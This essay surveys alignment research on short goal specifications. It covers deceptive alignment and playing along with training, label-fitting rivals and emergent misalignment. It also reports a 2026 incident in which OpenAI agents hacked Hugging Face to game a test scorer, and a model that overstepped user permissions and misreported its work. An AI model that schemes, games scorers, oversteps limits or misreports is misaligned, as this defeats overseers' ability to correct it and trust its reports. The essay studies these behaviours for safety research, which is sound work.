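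A short target makes it easier for training to rule out wrong goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and others, 2019) suggests training on situations chosen to expose them. Every wrong goal that training could reach more easily than the right one must lead to worse results in at least one situation. If the ease of reaching a goal depends only on its length in bits, the number of these rivals grows exponentially with the length of the right goal. There are about a million strings shorter than 20 bits and about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ shorter than 8,000 bits. One situation can expose many rivals at once, but ruling out every rival to an 8,000-bit goal still looks hopeless compared with doing the same for a 20-bit goal.

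These sums are only illustrations. Networks don't number their concepts, and nobody knows how much an extra bit matters in training. The sums also assume that an agent keeps its goal in one place, and that training can replace the goal without changing anything else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs* (2023), and contrasts it with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. He thinks people are somewhere in between. Someone may not want a biscuit until she walks past the tin, and a bond trader may do better with trained instincts than by reasoning out each trade. A messy system may have no single place to store a 20-bit pointer. Giving it a new goal could mean changing its habits, tastes and patterns of attention as well, which would take many more bits.

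### What a genome can specify

The human genome is a useful case because it is fixed before a brain has learned any concepts, yet most people come to care about one another. In *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) asks how this can happen. A designer who wants an AI to value trees can't write a program before training that counts the trees represented in the AI's world model, because she doesn't yet know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner argues that the genome similarly can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death or a friend, because those concepts don't form at predictable places in the brain.

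The genome can specify circuits attached to the senses because the nerve cells from the eye arrive in predictable places. Turner's example is an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. He infers that most human values come from fairly simple inborn machinery like this and general rules of learning. He relates the argument to Byrnes's work on social instincts, which Byrnes calls tricky because of the "symbol grounding problem", the difficulty of connecting an internal signal to what it stands for.

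Turner doubts that a genetically specified circuit could find the concept of a person by its location in the brain, even if the brain usually represents edges in one area, shapes in the next and people a fixed distance further on. The brains of people born blind divide up their functions very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location would miss the concept, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. He first gave less than a 4 percent chance that evolution had found some other way to build such a circuit. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8 percent. He later lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of old research that traced chicks' pecking, which looks inborn, to movements they make inside the egg.

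One reader thought evolution had solved the problem many times by what he called proxy matching. A crude inborn circuit responds to roughly the right thing during a critical period, and a learned circuit that responds to the same thing gradually takes over. Imprinting in birds seems to work like this. A gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, though some goslings imprinted on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Another reader pointed out that animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had complex brains, so a newer brain could attach its goals to signals from the body. Turner said this made him less certain, but he didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to specify.

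All three accounts combine a short inborn specification with long experience of the world, which supplies the detail. Human values can still be complex, because a short rule can produce complicated results from complicated input. But the rule may be longer than it looks, because it works inside a body with hormones and a sense of pain, and among people who already have a culture.

Human evolution should encourage a designer in one respect, since a short specification can evidently lead to agents that care about people. It is less encouraging about whether a designer can choose what the agents care about. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, and hardly anyone cares about that for its own sake. Hubinger and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to limits on what could be observed. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a person who cared about spreading it would have needed an inborn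 model of it. Food and pain took much less to specify because they are directly related to sensory input. An AI that reads what people write has an advantage here because its input contains plenty of evidence about what people want.

### Three ways to score well

Suppose training is so long and varied that a system can score well only if it knows what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this knowledge could be connected to the system's goal.

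Suppose an inspector watches three carers every day for a year. Anna happens to want everything her patient wants, each thing for its own sake, including having the radio off. Beth wants him to have whatever he wants, and she has learned that he wants the radio off. Clara wants to run her own care home, where she will cut the staff by half, and she needs a good reference first. The inspector sees the same excellent care from all three.

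| Route | The system's goal | Length of the goal | Extra work while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains the values (Anna) | A full copy of what training rewards | Long | None |
| It refers to them (Beth) | Whatever training rewards, as its world model represents it | Short | It has to work out what training rewards |
| It plays along (Clara) | Something else | Can be short | It has to work out what training rewards and when it can safely stop |

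The post *does sgd produce deceptive alignment* compares the three to Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. Jesus wants what God wants, Luther wants to do what the Bible says, and Pascal obeys because he has worked out that obeying is the better bet. The SGD in the title is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training networks by many small corrections.

The second route gives designers less than its name suggests, because the system refers to whatever training rewards, which may differ from what the designers meant. Beth would be following the inspector's checklist, whose quality depends on the person who wrote it.

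Playing along with training can be the best plan even for a very simple system. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, training rewards a robot for going to corner A of a grid, but the robot wants to reach corner B. It will make five trips, and training can change its goal only after the first two. If it heads for B at once, training changes its goal and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice, its goal survives and it can go to B on the remaining three trips. To follow this plan, the robot has to care about later trips, know that training is selecting for A, and expect that training will eventually stop being able to change its goal.

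If training favours short goals, Anna is at a disadvantage, because her goal needs 8,000 bits. The other two can have goals of 20 bits and get the rest of the information from their surroundings. But Anna has an advantage if training favours speed, because she never has to work out why something matters. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the extra reasoning a pointer requires with a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realise that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. So if training penalises slow computation, it may favour ready-made values over pointers. Those values may not be the right ones, because a rough substitute that saves a lot of computation can score better than an exact goal that requires it.

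Length alone doesn't determine whether training would favour Beth or Clara. *does sgd produce deceptive alignment* argues from numbers that there will be few Luthers, because robustly pointing to the Bible is hard, while anyone with Pascal's beliefs about God could become a Pascal. Suppose that one in a thousand of the million concepts, taken as a goal, would give a system a reason to play along. There would then be 1,000 goals like Clara's for every one like Beth's, all of them 20 bits long.

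But Clara has extra work to do. Carlsmith lists deciding to play along, checking whether the moment has come to stop, and perhaps covering up early attempts. These steps take time, and the instructions for them may also take up space in the network. Suppose the instructions add 15 bits. Each goal like Clara's is then 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times less likely than Beth's, and all 1,000 together are about 33 times less likely than Beth's. If the instructions add only 5 bits, the 1,000 goals together are about 31 times more likely. Nobody has measured this figure, and Hubinger and colleagues think that on complex tasks the extra work could be small compared with the task itself.

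Carlsmith's best guess is that a direct comparison favours systems that don't scheme, because of this extra reasoning. He adds that someone who works for an ulterior motive may be worse at the job. In his example, an animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. However hard he tries, his horror slows him down, and a colleague who loves the work outperforms him. But Carlsmith doesn't consider this decisive, since spies often do well in governments they despise.

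He also points out that some of Hubinger's later work neglects a system that wants the reward itself. Such a system has no secret plans and doesn't care about people. Its goal is the other 20-bit pointer, "what raters reward", and it would do at least as well in training as Beth.

### What people labelled as a bridge

*Stable Pointers to Value II* explains why more data may not remove this rival. Demski had already defined the goal in terms of the system's world model instead of its camera picture, so a film of bridge-building on a television no longer counted. In this setup, people show the system many situations and label some of them as bridge-building, and the system learns which states of its world model fit the label.

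The system could learn the concept "bridge" or the concept "the situations that people recorded for my training and labelled as bridges". The second fits every label by definition, so it always fits at least as well as the first. A designer can rule out the television by labelling a few televisions as failures, but she can't rule out the second concept this way, because she would need a situation that people had labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

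No choice of training examples can separate being a bridge from having the label, because every example has a label. One reader wondered whether this was ordinary overfitting, but more varied examples can correct that. For instance, a system that learned to play the piano in a green room might conclude that green walls are part of piano-playing, and lessons in a blue room would correct the mistake.

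Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because a preference for short explanations can then favour the wrong concept. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and get 50 of them wrong, perhaps because a pier looks like a bridge from the shore. "Bridge" then fits only 9,950 labels, and a system has to list the exceptions to account for the rest. Picking out 50 situations from 10,000 takes about 450 bits. Explaining all the labels with the right concept therefore takes 20 + 450 = 470 bits, while "what people labelled as a bridge" needs no list and might still take only 20. Collecting ten times as much data with the same error rate increases the length of the list to about 4,500 bits.

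A system with the wrong concept of a bridge would have a reason to get its work labelled as a bridge in the training records, whether or not anyone could drive across it. Similarly, a system with the wrong concept of human values would aim for good ratings.

Demski proposes asking people about made-up cases. They could be asked to imagine a world where nobody records or labels anything but a road crosses a river, and to say whether the river has a bridge. They will say yes, while the rival concept implies that it doesn't. For a care home, the question might be whether a patient is well looked after on an island with no inspectors. For this to work, the system has to describe the concepts it is considering in terms people can understand, which Demski admits raises a whole new set of difficulties. The method also doesn't rule out another rival concept, "whatever people say when asked about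 made-up cases", which fits the new answers as well as the old.

### Which comes first, the values or the pointer?

The comparison of lengths matters most if training can reach any solution, wherever it starts. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says that researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well, so he considers two cases. If path dependence is low, training ends up in much the same place whatever happens along the way, whereas if it is high, what a system learns early affects what it becomes.

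There is some evidence for the first case. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that, at least in some settings, training gives roughly the result one would get by drawing networks at random until one performed well enough. If that holds generally, the order in which a network learns things doesn't affect where it ends up. Evolution may be an example of the second case, since it works by small steps and has apparently had great difficulty producing wheels, though wheels might not be much use to an animal. Several copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes generalised very differently after training on the same data. Carlsmith notes that this shows the effect of different starting values and is compatible with Mingard's picture. He guesses that the path does matter, and thinks this makes scheming more likely, because a system might come across a suitable goal early and then protect it.

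If the order in which a network learns concepts affects its final goal, it may settle on other goals before it can form a pointer to human values. For example, a network trained by trial and error to look after people may learn early that smiles, tidy rooms and an absence of crying go together with reward. It may pursue these before it has any concept of what somebody wants, and its goal may already be settled by the time it has that concept. A participant in one online discussion raised this worry about attempts to train a pointer. He expected training to favour the pointer if only simplicity counted, but argued that systems form concepts such as beauty and suffering before they can represent human desires. Designers might then end up with an agent devoted to a fixed balance of beauty, joy, autonomy and a couple of hundred other values, some of them peculiar to its trainers.

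Hubinger and colleagues give a general reason to expect this order. Training adjusts each part of a network to suit the other parts as they are at the time, so parts that depend on few others tend to develop first. A part that identifies why smiles matter doesn't help until the network can produce smiles. They therefore expect systems to become good at pursuing substitutes first, and possibly to turn to the real objective later.

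They also see a problem with timing. A system's goal can't refer to what training rewards until the system has a model of it. Once it has that model, it may meet the conditions for playing along, like the robot that goes to corner A. If it does, it will behave as a system with the right pointer would, leaving training no mistakes to correct.

Carlsmith describes another way a late change could go wrong. Suppose a system wants smiles in the present conversation. Making its goal match the reward exactly might take many corrections, and the goal would stay slightly wrong until the last one. Changing "in this conversation" to "in all future conversations" might take only one. The system would then have a reason to get maximum reward now, so that training leaves its goal intact for later. This assumes that the system knows it is in training.

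Modern language models learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing before anyone rewards them for helping, so they have concepts of what people want before they have much of a goal. This removes the objection that a model's goals would form before it had a concept of human values to point to. But the same writing describes raters, rewards and the training of AI systems, so the concepts needed for rival pointers become available at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently capable model may even be close to understanding its own situation by the end of this first stage.

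### Choosing a loss function or shaping what grows

Turner's objection to treating a compressed pointer as a loss function led to a longer exchange in the comments on Demski's 2021 post. Turner would rather ask how to train an AI whose thinking reliably develops into caring about people, however its own concepts represent that. The loss function, the formula that scores a system's answers, is one influence on this, but the order of the lessons and the design of the network may matter as much. Turner argued that anyone who splits the problem into choosing the right loss function and getting the system to adopt it has also accepted that the loss function should represent the goal.

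The genome supports Turner on this point, because an inborn liking for cute faces may help make people care about children even though it doesn't represent a child's welfare. The bridge example supports Demski's worry that designers still have to know what their signals are evidence of, since a network can fit a signal perfectly and learn the wrong thing from it.

In his reply, Demski suggested that they might really be disagreeing about precautions and the order of teaching. He would first get a system to understand that its task is to pick up human values. After that, mistakes would do less harm, and the system could do much of the remaining work itself. He compared this to making a system corrigible before trying to give it other good properties. He favoured this order mainly because he was pessimistic about teaching values directly. He pictured a group of people arguing about which values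 to teach. Even if they had read both the neuroscience and the moral philosophy, and they agreed, he would not be especially optimistic about their choice.

Turner accepted that direct teaching would be hard to correct but questioned whether Demski's first lesson would be easier. "I value doing right by humans, though I'm unsure what 'humans' refers to" is an unusual thing to value. By contrast, Turner does value people having plenty of resources and being free to use them wisely for their own purposes. A goal that takes few bits to state may still be rare among minds that learn from experience, while a longer one may develop easily. The carer in her first week has Demski's kind of goal, but as a child she felt affection for particular people before she could have put it into words.

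They came closer to agreeing about writing assumptions down. Demski thinks it is good engineering practice to write down, as explicitly as possible, the tendencies a learner should have, because this makes it easier to understand what is going on. He doesn't insist that a real system follow the written version exactly, and he isn't attached to utility functions.

The exchange didn't settle which goal to teach first, because that depends on how training works in practice and can't be worked out by counting bits. If designers can check a system's understanding before giving it much power, Demski's order seems safer, because a mistaken list of values leaves less room for correction. Without such a check, designers may be unable to tell a system that is trying to learn human values from one that has only learned to say it is.

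### Feedback on how to read the goal

Ordinary training scores what a system does, so it can miss differences in what the system wants. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a training room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that wants light and a system that wants to press buttons both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes when the lamp lights up, so the training record contains evidence about which goal the designers meant, but training compares only the systems' behaviour, which is identical.

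Demski makes the same point about any part of a network that models the feedback itself instead of what the feedback is about. Such a part scores very well on the feedback, so the feedback can't weaken it. Turner doubted that the problem applied to systems that never come to care about reward. Demski replied that every concrete kind of feedback he knows of has a similar problem, which arises when a system too literally equates the process that produces the feedback with the truth the feedback is meant to teach.

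As a remedy, he suggests giving feedback on how the system interprets its goal, as well as on what it does. If it considered a plan to make a patient easier to please, its overseers would tell it that the plan rests on a misreading of "what he wants". They would say the same if it started to treat its ratings as the goal. The aim is to correct the system's thinking before it leads to a bad action, including one that would have earned a good rating.

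Demski mentions strong starting assumptions as another way to favour the right interpretation. In the example with 10,000 labelled situations, a system that began with a 100-bit handicap against "what people labelled as a bridge" would still prefer that interpretation, because the 50 mistakes count for 450 bits in its favour. A 1,000-bit handicap would be enough at first but would fail once people had labelled 100,000 situations. No fixed handicap is safe if the data keep growing and people keep making mistakes. The system has to treat labels only as evidence about the target, however well "what people labelled" fits the data.

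This is why Demski adds that the system must treat every signal, including the new feedback, as a proxy. Otherwise the system could learn "the interpretation my overseers approve of", another short concept that fits everything they say, and satisfy it by learning to describe its thoughts in acceptable words. The overseers also need to see what the system is thinking. Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2019 that the tools then available for looking inside networks were too limited to select systems by their inner workings, and they worried that the checker might have to be better at finding problems than the system was at hiding them. Yudkowsky had described a similar approach in an early work on friendly AI, but Demski doesn't think that work has enough detail to make the idea succeed.

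## What do today's language models show?

Language models trained on human writing pick up concepts of what people want, so a developer can tell a model to do what is good for people without defining "good". Researchers can test whether such a short statement of purpose changes what the model does, and whether the change holds in situations its training didn't cover.

### Training on one principle

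In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could learn good conduct from little more than the principle "do what's best for humanity". They worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and used its constitutional AI method, in which a language model with a list of written principles replaces human raters.

A language model wrote 97,706 questions meant to bring out worrying traits, such as a wish for power or self-preservation. Another model wrote two answers to each question. A third model, which had learned only to predict text, chose between the answers using one of nine wordings of the same principle, picked at random. In one wording, the model had to choose the answer that somebody who deeply loves humanity would prefer. A preference model learned from these choices to score answers, and a chatbot then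 learned to write answers with high scores. Nobody had taught the third model what is good for humanity, so it relied on what it had learned from predicting text.

To isolate the effect of the principle, Kundu and colleagues also trained two preference models on the same questions and answers. The choices between answers followed specific rules against five traits for one model and the nine general wordings for the other. The general version did nearly as well on some traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, preferring the safer answer only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity. Similarly, a carer who knows only that she should do what is best for her patient may never guess that the care home forbids her to accept presents.

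The general principle worked well only in the largest preference models, which had 175 billion parameters, and much less well in those with 52 billion. The same large model had chosen the answers in every case, so the smaller preference models learned from equally good examples.

Paid testers judged the resulting chatbot nearly as harmless as one trained on specific rules about harm, and just as helpful, as long as its training also rewarded helpfulness. Without that reward, it became evasive. In one test, the researchers asked each chatbot what it would do if other people wanted something it needed to survive. The rule-trained chatbot suggested hiding the thing and building up its power. The chatbot trained on the good of humanity said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

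However, the instruction was less general than it looks. Several of the nine wordings mention threats to humanity or an AI's own interests, and the training questions were based on 44 examples that people had written about the five traits. The chatbot therefore received strong hints about where to apply the principle. The tests also mostly measured what the chatbot said, and a chatbot that has stopped talking about power may still seek it when it can act.

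The principle also leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity, and its answer will depend on the culture, language and period of the text it learned from. Kundu and colleagues considered this problem potentially huge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may struggle to notice such a bias before releasing the model. More detailed principles also gave Kundu and colleagues finer control over particular harms.

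### Reasons as well as rules

More recent work tests whether a model behaves better in new situations if its training explains the values behind its rules. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used constitutions that describe who the model is, and its results agree with several other studies in which explanations of values generalised better than rules or demonstrations, possibly because "I am risk-averse" describes the model's character in every situation, while "whenever X happens, do Y" covers only X.

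A model can need a lot of training text to learn something that has a short description. Gemma, an open model from Google, began to improve only after training on more than about two million tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this is about the length of fifteen long novels.

It is also hard to tell how much such training achieves, because most models already try to be honest and avoid harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) avoids this problem by adding arbitrary rules that a model would not follow anyway, such as a preference for six particular cheeses. It compares three constitutions with the same five rules. One gives no reasons, one tells the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigns them, and one derives four of the rules from the fifth, which is to be pro-American. This comparison lets researchers separate the effect of a rule from the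 effect of the reason for it.

Developers face the same choice when they write documents for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and it explains the rules it does set. It worries that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model that always recommended professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was no use to the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people. Anthropic also uses ethical words in their ordinary sense without defining goodness, and hopes that Claude will be good in whatever sense those words turn out to have. This makes that part of the document a compressed pointer.

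Anthropic doesn't rely on the pointer alone. A few absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, apply whatever Claude concludes. For now, Claude should also put human oversight ahead of its broader ethical judgment, because its training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic considered training an AI to care only about conforming to some outside authority, which is close to Harms's proposal, and decided against it. If such an AI rejected conformity, it would have no other values to fall back on.

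OpenAI gives the broad aim a smaller role in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's above those of developers and users. In versions from late 2025, OpenAI tells its models never to treat its mission of benefiting humanity as their reward function or as an instruction to act on their own. They should use the mission to understand what the specific rules are for. A carer with this attitude would think about the purpose of visiting hours before turning away a dying man's daughter, but she wouldn't abolish visiting hours because she thought patients would be better off.

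### When a narrow lesson spreads

Anthropic's worry about narrow rules has some experimental support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It recommended violence to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant.

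Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed it was highly unexpected.

A model trained on examples of bad medical advice can fit them by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. The second may be the simpler change, because the model doesn't have to check whether a question is medical. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, taught a model the narrow version by penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. But the general version fitted the medical examples better for a change of the same size, and it was more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the course of training to look for other solutions.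 They found none that fitted the examples equally well and left the model clearly better behaved on other subjects.

This is some evidence that real networks can learn a broad concept rather than a narrow one when both fit the training data. How the change spreads is still unclear. One explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, from human writing, and that training on bad advice leads it to play a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, supports this explanation by identifying features inside the model that can increase or reduce the harmful behaviour.

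Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They trained six models on harmful examples, in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 requests that someone could answer in a harmful way. Before the training, they measured how similar each request was to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. The less similar a request was, the less harmful the trained model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

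This evidence has weaknesses. A language model judged how harmful the answers were, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.60). In three of the four datasets, the requests most similar to the training examples were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The fourth dataset, insecure code, showed the same decline without this problem.

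The dispute matters for teaching a model a good purpose. If training selects a character, a few good examples might select one that also behaves well in unfamiliar situations. If the effect depends on similarity, a good lesson may weaken in those situations, where an agent has the least specific guidance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that both accounts could be partly right. In all nine of its experimental conditions, a lesson taught to one persona spread further if researchers had first made that persona behave more like the model's default one.

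Many researchers measure the effect with a handful of questions and a single overall score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and thirteen datasets with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall score could behave badly in quite different ways. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the prompts themselves did not cause the bad behaviour. The researchers did each training run only once, however, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

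*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is easily disturbed. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the improvement to answer length. When they made the lengths comparable, they could repeatedly make the model worse and then better again.

### Does good conduct spread too?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in the opposite direction. They replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations in which the model was rewarded for fifteen good traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction. They gave a second model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

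The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers and OpenAI teams built independently. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

In a stricter version, the new conversations were all about health, and the tests covered only other subjects. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. In one test, models could complete programming tasks only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best. The gain on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance. The broader training also gave a model some protection against later training on unsafe medical answers, though the researchers haven't isolated the reason.

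This is the best evidence so far that good conduct can spread from one subject to others. But it doesn't show that one sentence is enough, because every training conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. The work also comes from OpenAI and relies partly on its internal tests. If a single character governed a model's conduct, models that did well on one test should usually do well on others. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but low enough that a model could be honest and still reckless.

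*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four broad purposes, each set out in a constitution. Three came from ethical theories about duties, consequences and virtues. The fourth made the AI subordinate to humanity and concerned only with humanity's good. The researchers trained a small model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety answers from a single category, such as harassment. Under each constitution, the model became safer in other categories too. It also came to endorse statements typical of the theory behind its constitution.

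The constitution that did best after broad safety training was not always the one that generalized best from narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that a purpose generalizes well only if the model has already learned the outlook behind it well. If so, designers can't judge a short pointer by its wording alone, because two equally short purposes could lead to very different conduct in a new situation. But the model had only 7 billion parameters and no prior safety training. Some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing other requests more readily once it had learned to refuse one kind.

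Good behavior may also generalize less readily from training than bad behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training. Good datasets reduced its misaligned answers or left them roughly unchanged, but some harmless datasets written by people increased them from 7 percent of answers to up to three times that rate. The paper does not establish what caused the increase.

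All these tests score recorded conduct, so they can't expose a model that only pretends to have the intended goals. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that a model which follows a rule only when somebody would notice a violation can earn more reward than one that always follows it. Suppose a care home rewards speed and a clean record. One carer always locks the medicine cupboard. Another locks it only when someone might check, which saves her ten minutes a day. Both have clean records, but the second finishes earlier, so the home rewards her more. Training could likewise favour a model that behaves like the second carer, even if nobody intended it.

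The argument applies less directly to training on documents that explain good conduct, because such training doesn't reward or punish actions. But these documents also contain no evidence about what a model does when nobody notices. The argument is strongest for a model that can tell when it is unobserved and has learned to use this. The second carer's policy has an extra condition, since it requires watching for inspectors, and the results on narrow training suggest that networks often learn the policy with fewer conditions. We would have to study real agents to learn how often this happens under heavy pressure to succeed.

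### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published a report in August.

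According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded instead that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

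The people who set the test presumably wanted an honest measure of what the agents could do. An agent that shared that goal would have no reason to deceive the scorer. The agents behaved more like the cleaning robot whose goal is a high reading from its box, whether or not the floor is clean. Their behavior fits a short goal such as "what the scorer accepts".

It doesn't prove that any of them had such a goal. Long training on automatically scored tasks might leave an agent with a habit of examining scorers. The agents also read one another's messages, so a few could have led the rest, and the 700 participants are not 700 independent pieces of evidence.

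At least one agent refused to join in. According to the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, that agent described what another agent seemed to be doing as malicious. The refusal shows that an agent in this situation could recognise the wrong and act on that judgment, but not whether the agents that took part failed to recognise it or recognised it and carried on.

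The agents' statements may not settle the question. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. One reader of the report objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms of access. METR has since called on companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

OpenAI found a less dramatic version of the problem in its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standard. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less likely to give up early, but it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission or used outside services when this was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI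 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes didn't accurately report what it had and hadn't done.

A person who gives an agent a task usually wants it to finish the task and stay within limits she may not have mentioned. A goal such as "do what the user means" covers both. Finishing the task is much easier to measure than staying within those limits, so training that rewards finished tasks can improve the first at the expense of the second. That may be what happened to Astra, but OpenAI has not yet established the cause. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

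METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. This excludes overstepping caused by misunderstanding the user. An agent that knowingly oversteps has understood the user and acted otherwise, so better understanding would not help.

### Does understanding human values mean caring about them?

Researchers have argued about this since chatbots became good at answering moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) divided the problem into two parts. The first is to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. The second is to get an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates as good. He argued that researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had presented both parts as hard.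 He thought GPT-4 was evidence that the first was easier than they had thought, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about people.

Barnett means more by such a function than understanding, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gave a sensible answer when someone asked, so people could use its judgments. Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence of what MIRI had expected. In it, Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, but GPT-4 would have known when to stop filling the cauldron.

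MIRI's defenders reply that the argument was always about whether an AI would care what people want, since it could know exactly what they want and have no interest in providing it. MIRI's research agenda gave the example that people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this hasn't made them disapprove of contraceptives. On this view, most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal. But Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early.

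Barnett is right that the early arguments treated specifying values as a serious problem in its own right, and that current models have made part of it easier. A goal can be as short as "whatever this model approves of when asked", because the model supplies the detail. Yudkowsky's side is also right that somebody still has to get an agent to adopt that goal.

Goodhart's law also causes problems when the two parts interact. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person and wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about ten bad plans will probably get ten correct answers. An agent that searches a million bad plans for ones the model approves will find about a thousand.

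Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment. He points out that Yudkowsky, in his early essay on wishes, asked only for the judgments a person would actually make, and has since said he would settle for an AI that almost certainly doesn't kill everyone. Barnett's argument is fair for an agent that follows ordinary instructions and considers a few plans, but weaker for one that searches hard for plans a judge will approve, because even a modest aim can fail if the search finds one of the rare plans the judge approves by mistake.

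Evidence since 2023 partly supports each side. Training a model on narrow examples can change its behaviour on many other subjects, which suggests that its concepts of good and bad behaviour help determine what it learns. A model that understands these concepts may therefore be easier to train to care, at least in the sense of behaving well more widely. But models also understand scorers and raters, and in July hundreds of capable agents directed their effort at a scorer.

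To find out which understanding guides a model's behavior, researchers would need to observe it in situations where helping people and earning a high score require different actions, and where it has no reason to think anyone is checking.
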